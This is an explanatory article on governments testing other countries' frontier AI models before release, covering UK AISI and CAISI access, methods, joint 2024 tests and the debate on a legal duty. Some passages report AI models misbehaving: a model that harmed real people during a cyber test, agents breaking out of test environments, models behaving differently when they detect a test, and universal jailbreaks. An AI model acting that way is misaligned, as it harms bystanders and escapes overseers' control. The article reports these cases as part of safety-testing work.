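# Foreign government testing of frontier AI models before release

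## What pre-release testing by a foreign government involves

In foreign government testing of frontier AI models, a government body examines the most capable models made by another country's companies, usually before their public release. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, published findings from its tests of three models made by Anthropic, a company in San Francisco. One was what UK AISI called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy from before the model's launch. British law did not require Anthropic to allow the tests, which concerned alignment, meaning whether a model acts as the people responsible for it intend.

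Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other governments learn what a new model can do from the developer's account or from experiments after its release, unless they arrange to test it beforehand. This is called pre-deployment or pre-release testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by UK AISI, gave several reasons for governments to do it: someone without a stake in the product should check companies' safety claims, developers can fix weaknesses that outsiders find, and a state tester can contribute national-security knowledge. The institute did not offer to certify models as safe because it thought the science was too young.

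### The British and American institutes

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its home page advertises more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". Companies give this access voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI does not ask for that power either, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

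Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's news list. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

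The centre's newest name stems from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces to remarks in July 2025. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use "super intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an executive order requiring the executive branch to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new term and is marked as modified on 30 September. By 12 October both UK AISI and Reuters were using the centre's new name. The renaming followed from the new rule on terminology and almost certainly happened in the three weeks after the UN speech. Most of the tests the centre has published carry the older abbreviation, CAISI.

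Under its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses the systems of "adversary" countries, including for backdoors (hidden ways into a system). The remit gives it no power to stop a release. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported that it had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. This matters to a foreign partner because the American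 body it works with on technical questions is now closer to the people who set trade and security policy.

### From agreement to release

Testing begins with an agreement between the government and the developer. By the end of 2025 the British government had memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. According to AISI's review of that year, all three include commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft followed in May 2026 with agreements in both the United States and Britain. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on testing its frontier models and assessing the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop harmful use. It does not specify how many days the testers get or what form of access they have, details that determine how useful a test is.

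The developer then supplies an unfinished version of the model. Training may still be under way, and the filters around the model may not yet exist. For example, METR, a private American evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. METR used an API, a network connection that lets a tester use a model while the files stay with the developer, along with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company. A government tester in the same position has to ask whether the released model is still the one it tested.

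Time is short as well. In its 2024 post UK AISI described three tiers of testing, with surprising results in one tier triggering the next:

- Light, automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests, with custom work to draw out the model's abilities and some probing by experts, which take another one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, with full expert teams and sometimes trials on human volunteers, which take several weeks.

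Testing a model that raised concern at every stage would therefore take well over a month. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days would cover the light and standard tiers but leave little time for the third, which is meant for the most worrying models.

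The testers report to the developer first. If they have found a way around a safeguard, the company can fix it before launch, which is probably the most direct benefit of testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with the two institutes covered cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, and later included attacks on the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

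Test results reach the public in different ways. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which appeared in Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model). Some British results appear in posts on single models, and others only in aggregate, as in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of tests. In the United States, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News. The centre's news list has an entry on a Chinese model released that same month, so the halt may affect reports on American models more than those on Chinese ones.

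The developer decides whether to release a model. A government's findings can influence that decision, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make it. In the clearest recent case of restraint, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's system card attributes this decision to its large gain in capability.

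### Levels of access

Two tests of the same model can differ a great deal in what they are able to discover, depending on what the developer provides.

| Access | What a tester can find | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | How the model behaves for any customer, safeguards included | Almost nothing new, but the findings come after launch |
| Early API | The same, while the developer can still change the model | An unannounced product; the tester's questions also reach the developer's servers |
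| Version with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Dangerous output, and a model with fewer brakes |
| View of the model's reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test, cheats, or fails for a trivial reason | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Weights | All of this, plus the model's internal activity and the effect of retraining, on the tester's own machines | The whole model, which anyone with a copy can run and alter |

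The version with reduced safeguards lets testers tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is refusing to share it. If an ordinary model gives no useful help with a pathogen, either could be true. To find out, the tester must find a jailbreak, an input or method that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards, and that can use up much of a short test. Developers already make versions with reduced safeguards for some customers. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

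According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI ran Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards of the general-release model, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The test took place after release, but a pre-release test of the same design would carry the same risk. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

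Access to a model's reasoning matters because the model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave in later use. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness that a model expresses in words from awareness visible only in its internal activity. A tester with API access and the reasoning text can look for the first kind. Detecting the second requires tools that read the model's internals, and therefore access to the weights or help from the developer. Using such tools, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit. An outside tester who sees only the model's answers cannot check that figure.

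A developer can also offer intermediate access, for instance by letting outsiders retrain a model through an API without giving them the weights. Testing can put the government's own secrets at risk too, because the questions it sends to a company's servers may reveal which weapons or attack routes worry it. UK AISI has acknowledged that detailed work on paths to harm often needs highly sensitive information, so a cautious state has reason to hold back some of its best questions.

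### What the testers look for

Most government tests fall into four areas. To test biological and chemical knowledge, UK AISI has models answer open-ended questions, which a second model grades against marking schemes written by specialists. Experts also question the model directly. The most informative and most expensive method is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another uses existing tools such as internet search. Because it would be unsafe to have volunteers make a weapon, the tasks are harmless substitutes, and the conclusion depends on how closely they resemble making one.

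Cyber capability is easier to score. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model must break in and retrieve it. Success is easy to verify, and challenges can range from exploiting a single flaw to completing a chain of many steps. UK AISI also builds simulated networks to test longer attacks. It found early on that a model's performance varies greatly between branches of hacking, so a low score in one branch is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

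Tests of autonomous work measure how far a model gets without human help. The tester runs the model in software that supplies tools and handles errors, then gives it a long task or an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money. The tester wants to learn whether the model could act for long periods in ways that limit human oversight. The alignment tests of Opus 4.5 are similar, though they concern what a model tends to do more than what it can do.

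To test a model's safeguards, testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from it. They need the product as customers will get it, so a version with reduced safeguards is useless for these tests. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

In the first three areas, a score is closer to a minimum estimate of a model's capability than to a maximum. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, added tools, retraining and repeated attempts. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that its own elicitation was a long way from what a determined attacker could achieve, and in 2026 it showed that letting agents use more computing power is enough to change the capability it measures. A short pre-release test can therefore provide strong evidence that a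 model has a capability, but only weak evidence that it lacks one. The model may also work out where it is running. In an experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a closed-off part of UK AISI's research platform identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

### Consent, open weights and legal duty

The pre-release testing described so far requires that the company agree and that its own government at least not object. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then withdrew the request in October.

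Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can run the model, remove its safeguards and study its internals without anyone's consent. That is more access than most partners get by agreement, but by then everyone else has the model too. Some testing may fall between a model's release and the publication of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a Chinese model that came out on 16 July 2026 and whose weights were due by 27 July. The two institutes seem to have tested it between those dates, presumably over the same kind of connection that any customer had.

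A state can instead require testing by law, as a condition of doing business on its territory, for foreign companies as well as its own. China requires a security assessment of many public chatbots before launch, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the European market. Britain has no such rule for frontier models. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA roles in securing the deployment of frontier models, but it lets companies decide whether to give early access, even to their own government.

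## How Britain's institute gained access to American models, 2023–2025

### What companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Britain's claim to early access rests largely on the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that AI poses significant risks. On the second day, a smaller group without China discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

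The only text from that session is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair. It says participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law. They would work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". Tests should take place before and after deployment, and governments would plan to share the results, where safe, with countries where the model was to be deployed.

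Read literally, the statement made the American government responsible for American models, with Britain as a possible helper. It left countries that only use a model some room to act, since it was "without prejudice" to their duty to protect their own citizens. But it included no promise by any company to give Britain a model, and it set no deadline or form of access.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, described a firmer agreement the same day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that "like-minded governments" and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also thanked the companies for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", so the UK already had some access, through the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's forerunner. The chair's statement does not include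 the promise of deeper access, and neither the government nor the companies seem to have published any written version of it.

Officials described the agreement in increasingly strong terms. In February 2024, the institute's chair wrote in the *third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on tests before and after release (he presumably counted Google and Google DeepMind as one). By May, a parliamentary committee described an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". Much of the later dispute was over whether companies had broken a promise, but the published text gives little support for the claim that they had made one.

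### The access disputes of 2024

Hogarth's February report also announced that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May, mentioned pre-deployment tests on only one frontier model and "real engagement" from the leading companies.

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had not given early access. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the findings in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with the institute before deployment and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former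 British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His position was close to the chair's statement, in which each government is responsible for the models made in its own country.

The May report and Politico could both be right if the institute had tested only one model early and Google DeepMind had supplied it, though Hogarth's plural would then overstate the number. Google DeepMind's own account is consistent with this. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. However, Politico relied on anonymous sources, and a company that shares an unannounced model has good reason to keep quiet about it, so other tests may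 have gone unreported.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the reports as a concern in its last major publication before the 2024 election, as Computer Weekly noted. In a statement carried by WiredGov, its chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, and to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Naming developers would have been easy, but its effect depended on the public believing that the companies had promised access.

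When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that it had given the model to UK AISI before deployment. The institute had finished its tests and shared the results with its American counterpart. The release came a little over three months after Claude 3, and Britain had passed no law requiring such access in the meantime. By October AISI had run several pre-deployment tests.

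### The memorandum with Washington

UK AISI could pass those results on under a memorandum of understanding that the British and American governments had signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model", meaning one already released. They would share information across all their work "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

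The mention of contracts protects the companies, because a developer that gives one institute a model under a confidentiality agreement can presumably decide what the other institute learns. The official summary does not mention sharing the models themselves, although the technology secretary, Donelan, included "share model access" when she described the deal in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The institutes soon went further than the summary, and in late 2024 they jointly tested two American models before release.

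The memorandum also partly addressed Clegg's objection. If two governments use the same methods and can exchange results, a company can satisfy both with one round of testing, so the foreign tester adds little to the company's burden.

A broader technology agreement between the two countries followed in September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government. Its passage on the institutes covers measurement and standards, understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and staff exchanges. That passage gives neither side a right to see the other's models early, so Britain's access still depended on the consent of each company and of Washington.

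### What the company agreements promise

From 2025 the British government also made agreements with individual developers. It published three of the texts, all in 2025: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. For Microsoft there are two announcements, one from the company and one from the AI Security Institute, titled *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

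| Company | Date | What it offers the institute | What it leaves to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Whether to share any model before release |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Collaboration that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, and work on safeguards | Whether to do any of these things, and whether to share models early |
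| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access to its frontier models", and more exchange of information, for 36 months | Which models, how early and in what form |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Research on methods for testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations | Timing and form of access |

All three published texts say they are voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI called the terms of its agreement "non-binding commitments to explore". Only Google DeepMind's text promises access to models, and it does not define what "priority" access means.

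The memoranda did not create British access. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute eight months before signing its memorandum, which does not mention early sharing. All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which suggests that the terms of access (how long a test lasts, who may see the model, what the institute may publish) are in confidential contracts. The public texts therefore do not show how good British access to a given company's models is.

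The memoranda mostly cover subjects other than testing. Anthropic's memorandum covers AI tools for public services, and OpenAI's covers data centres and the use of its models across government. Google DeepMind's includes a version of its Gemini model for schools and early access to its scientific tools for British researchers. The department that signed all three was also the institute's parent department. This gives the companies a commercial reason to stay on good terms with British officials. It also gives officials a reason to avoid a public dispute with a company whose investment they want, even though each memorandum keeps future government purchasing separate.

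### What two years of access produced

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems, and it pooled the results in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes testing both before and after deployment, and the systems include open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the total is not a count of systems to which AISI had early access.

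The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. A jailbroken model gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

The institute also measured how long its experts needed to find an attack. For one model, they needed ten minutes and used a publicly known weakness to make it comply with 98% of harmful requests. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The report's 40-fold difference in effort comes from comparing these two times.

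The figure may not generalize, because it compares only two models on one type of request, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. On one model, the testers needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but ten minutes for another type. They needed 20 minutes on an open-weight model. The effort for the same category of request differed at least tenfold between two recent models from different companies. The success rates also measure only whether a model complied, not whether its answers were correct or usable by a novice.

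In data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, the institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted being tricked. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. If so, an outside tester's findings help only if the developer acts on them.

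There is some evidence that developers did. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reported that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that work with developers had led to fixes. This does not show that the institute caused the 40-fold gain. Its own report attributes the progress to companies' better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Outside testers could have contributed most directly to the faster repairs.

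On capabilities, the report mainly describes how quickly models improved. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 the best completed about half. In 2025 a model for the first time completed an expert-level task, one that would usually require more than ten years' experience. Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power and copy itself onto it, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), later told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that tests published in May 2026 put the doubling time since late 2024 at five months, with the newest models ahead of even that trend.

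A short test can underestimate what a model can do. In one case, two weeks of concentrated work on the tools and instructions around a leading model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by almost ten percentage points.

The report does not name the companies behind its safeguard results. The institute explained that it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to cooperate, since none risks being named as the one whose safeguards were broken in ten minutes. But without names, customers and MPs cannot use the results to choose a safer product or press the worst performer.

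### Why companies cooperated

The institute can offer companies knowledge they lack. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argues that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, because this requires very sensitive information. Microsoft made the same point when it signed its agreement, describing the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. A company's biologists cannot normally read intelligence on which weapons programmes have failed and why. British testers can work with staff at the National Cyber Security Centre and government defence scientists, who have clearance to handle secret material. The argument is strongest for biological and cyber risks and weaker for alignment, where private evaluators such as METR do similar work without state secrets.

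Money and staff made the offer credible. In October 2024 AISI advertised £66 million a year in funding, priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and the backing of the prime minister's office. It also hired people the companies already knew. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth's main measure of the team's performance was its combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he reported as 168. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that the institute recruited well despite paying less than industry. A company is more likely to give an unreleased model to former colleagues who know how to handle it, and to believe them when they report a fault.

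Cooperation also had few drawbacks for the companies. The institute could not block a release, and it said in describing its methods that it planned to publish only a selection of results and withhold proprietary information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Developers therefore received free testing by specialists with little risk of public embarrassment.

The role of goodwill is harder to assess. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Brad Smith of Microsoft all praised the institute when it began, but months later, according to Politico, OpenAI had still not shared a model before release. Relations later deepened. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the British and American institutes, and Whittaker wrote in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this work involved "deep system access" supplied by the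 developers. Such access depends on engineers being willing to explain how their defences work.

All of these reasons are compatible with the main criticism of the system, that the company being tested sets the terms. A company can decide which model to share, how early and for how long, and can stop if it dislikes the results. A tester who hopes to be invited back has an incentive to be discreet. That incentive does not prove that UK AISI has softened a finding, and its report of universal jailbreaks in every system did not flatter its partners. The institute chooses models to test by their likely risk, judged by signs such as the computing power used in training, but before release it can test only those whose developers agree.

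### The debate on a legal duty

Ministers have resisted making access a legal obligation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This suits an AI tool used by a hospital or a bank, but not a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the aim there is to find the danger before anybody uses the model.

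Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments at several organisations, including the institute. In August ministers defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Three days later Narayan told Parliament of £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but did not announce a duty on companies to provide models.

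Two parliamentary committees then asked for legislation. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt a deployment. The MPs praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

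The government's position hardened in December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that legislating alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology.

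Like him, the committee's MPs note that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. But Parliament could impose a duty on anyone selling a model in Britain, wherever its developer is based. A company might then delay its British launch, as Reynolds fears. That risk seems small for companies that already share their models, because the law would require roughly what they already do. It seems larger for companies that do not share them, which are the ones the law would be meant to reach.

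A duty to share models would also have limits, which neither side has much reason to stress. It could require a company to hand over a working model, but it could hardly make the company lend its engineers or explain its defences willingly, and the institute's best results have depended on that help. It also could not settle a conflict with Washington. If Britain ordered an American company to share a model and the US government ordered the company to withhold it, the company would have to break one of the orders or stay out of the British market.

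## The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

The fullest public record of two governments testing the same model before release dates from late 2024. The British institute and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They summarised their main findings in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (19 November) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (18 December), each accompanied by a long technical report. They probably ran other joint tests whose results stayed private, since the British institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, already counted "several" in *Our First Year* in November.

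Both models failed most cyber tasks set at the level of a junior professional, and human experts beat them on most types of biology question. A year later, AISI reported that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The two models tested in 2024 are long obsolete, but the procedure still matters because the two institutes have continued to test models together, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3.

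### Access and preparation

US AISI had signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, so it did not have to rely on British access. Both technical reports describe the access as "a limited period" before release, without giving the number of days.

British staff tested both Sonnet and o1 through a connection to models running on the companies' own computers, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). British officials had asked for model weights in 2023, but the companies refused. Some researchers worried that a company with this arrangement could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning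 that a model able to give detailed experimental advice on harmless viruses could also give it on dangerous ones.

Anthropic also supplied a non-public "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet that does not refuse requests. The American testers needed it to grade answers to harmful questions, because an ordinary model might have refused.

AISI explained in October 2024 that it designs its experiments and drafts its report before it gets access to a model, and that it gives each company and each pre-release test a code name. Once they had access, staff at both institutes ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set", a group of practice tasks. They read the transcripts, fixed prompts or software that limited the model's performance, and then ran the full set. Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks prevents testers from tuning their software to the questions they will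 score.

The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers. Some of these faults persisted in the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made further repairs and ran everything again. The version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) therefore made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one that customers received. UK AISI had been considering doing most of its testing on early stand-ins for the final model to gain time, but the problems with o1 show the drawback of that approach.

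### The agent and the comparison models

A language model only produces text, so the institutes turned it into an agent to test it on hacking or programming. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent it all back. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and file editors, and the cyber tests also included a program for taking apart compiled software.

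The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models already on the market: the June 2024 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-preview (an earlier relative of o1). They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. These comparisons help show whether a release would give people dangerous abilities that they could not already buy.

In the first test, US AISI and UK AISI had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, so a small lead for Sonnet may come from the tuning. The institutes defended the tuning as the cautious choice because it made them less likely to miss a real jump in ability. They also spent far less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so a user with more money and patience could probably have got better results from any of the models.

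### Who ran which tests

The institutes described their work as "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called it parallel testing. Each institute chose its own tasks and was responsible for its own results.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test | Results withheld |
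| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges from a collection called Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving machine-learning models | Software, machine-learning and general reasoning tasks, over half of the types adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful questions | HarmBench, plus two sets that UK AISI had helped to create |

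US AISI relied almost entirely on public tests, which it had adapted, while UK AISI had built many of its own. Funding may explain some of this difference, since TIME put the British institute's funding at about ten times that of the American one. Outsiders can repeat public tests and often compare the results with human scores, but a model may have seen the answers in training. UK AISI found that Sonnet scored slightly lower on private cyber challenges than on public ones. The model may have seen some of the public answers, but with so few tasks, the difference could also be due to chance.

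US AISI ran its cyber and machine-learning tasks on Inspect, open-source testing software that UK AISI had written, and used jailbreaks that UK AISI had developed or modified. The two institutes discussed methods and how to interpret the results, used largely the same comparison models, and gave each developer their initial findings before its model was released. In June 2026, UK AISI released more of the software behind its tests, building on Inspect.

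Each government also brought in its own specialists. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA read the model's cyber transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Britain's Home Office helped write a private set of prompts asking the model for help with crime. A foreign government testing alone would have had only its own specialists.

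The institutes divided the work, so they rarely checked each other's results. If one had made a mistake in its cyber tests, the other's tests would not have exposed it, because they used different tasks.

### The main scores

The table shows each tested model's score next to the best comparison model's score from the same report. The percentages in different rows measure different things.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
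| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

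Two of these figures appear differently elsewhere in the same technical reports. For the best comparison model at improving machine-learning models, the first report gives 48% in its summary but 46% in its detailed results. The second report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary but 36% in its results. The shorter official post on o1 also gives 36%, so the 46% for o1 is almost certainly an error.

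### How a success rate is computed

US AISI let each model try each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times, with up to 100 messages per try. A try counted as a success only if the model submitted the hidden flag.

The upgraded Sonnet solved eight of the 40 challenges on all ten tries. It solved five others on nine, seven, four, four and two tries, and never solved the remaining 27. Overall, it succeeded on 106 of 400 tries, or 26.5%. It solved 13 of the 40 challenges, or 32.5%, at least once in ten tries. This second measure, called Pass@10, suits hacking well because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it has not.

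The best comparison model solved 14 challenges, so the gap of 2.5 percentage points in the table is a single challenge. To judge whether such a gap is meaningful, the testers calculated a standard error by dividing the standard deviation (the spread of scores across the 40 challenges) by the square root of 40. The standard error for Sonnet's 26.5% is 6.6 percentage points. It mostly reflects how much the score might change with a different set of 40 similar challenges. On this evidence, the two models were about equally good.

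The result for o1 is harder to dismiss. It solved 18 challenges (45%, with a standard error of 8 points), while the best comparison models solved 14 (35%, with a standard error of 7.6 points). Those ranges overlap, but all the models faced the same challenges, so their results can also be compared challenge by challenge. The o1 model solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one of those three on every try, and luck is not a plausible explanation for that. The result is weaker evidence about hacking in general. Compared with a model that solved 14 challenges, o1 solved four more and missed none that the other model solved. If two models were equally able, four differences would all favor the same model about one time in eight.

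Cybench also allows a rough comparison with humans, because it records how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge in the original contest. The upgraded Sonnet solved nine of the 11 challenges that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. No model in either report solved any of the 16 that had taken more than 75 minutes, the longest of which took almost 25 hours. Because these times come from the fastest teams among keen competitors, and team sizes varied between contests, they are better for ranking the challenges by difficulty than for estimating how long an ordinary professional would take.

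### The British cyber tests

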